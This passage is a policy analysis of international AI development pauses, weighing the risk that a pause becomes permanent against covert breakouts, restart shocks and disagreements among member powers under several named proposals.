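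Part of Barnett's own argument also suggests that a pause is less likely to become permanent. Barnett argues that a country that broke an indefinite pause could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, and that training would eventually become so cheap that only a global police state could prevent it. If so, most long pauses would collapse unless governments built such a state, and Barnett acknowledges that this can be read as an argument that an indefinite pause isn't feasible. The shrinking response window in Gan's model also suggests that permanence is less likely. Over the first few years, secret breakouts and failed renewals seem a greater threat to an agreement than permanence.

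The worry about restarting is harder to dismiss. On Gan's assumptions, a government that ended a three-year pause all at once would face 18 months' worth of AI progress in 3.6 months. It could reasonably hesitate to resume even if its scientists thought the systems were safe. Raising the limits in small steps, as Finke suggests, would make the first decision to resume less frightening, and Plan A's joint capability ceiling could do the same. Limiting the growth of computing power during the pause would slow the eventual restart and leave more time to respond to a breakout.

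How much the risk of permanence matters also depends on what happens when members disagree. Under the Scher draft, one great power could prolong the halt out of fear or self-interest after AI had become safe enough to build. Finke's plan has the opposite risk, because one impatient power could end the agreement while the danger remained by refusing an extension. For a government that considers a catastrophe far worse than a delay, ending the pause too early is the more serious mistake, since an unnecessary pause could still be lifted a year later.
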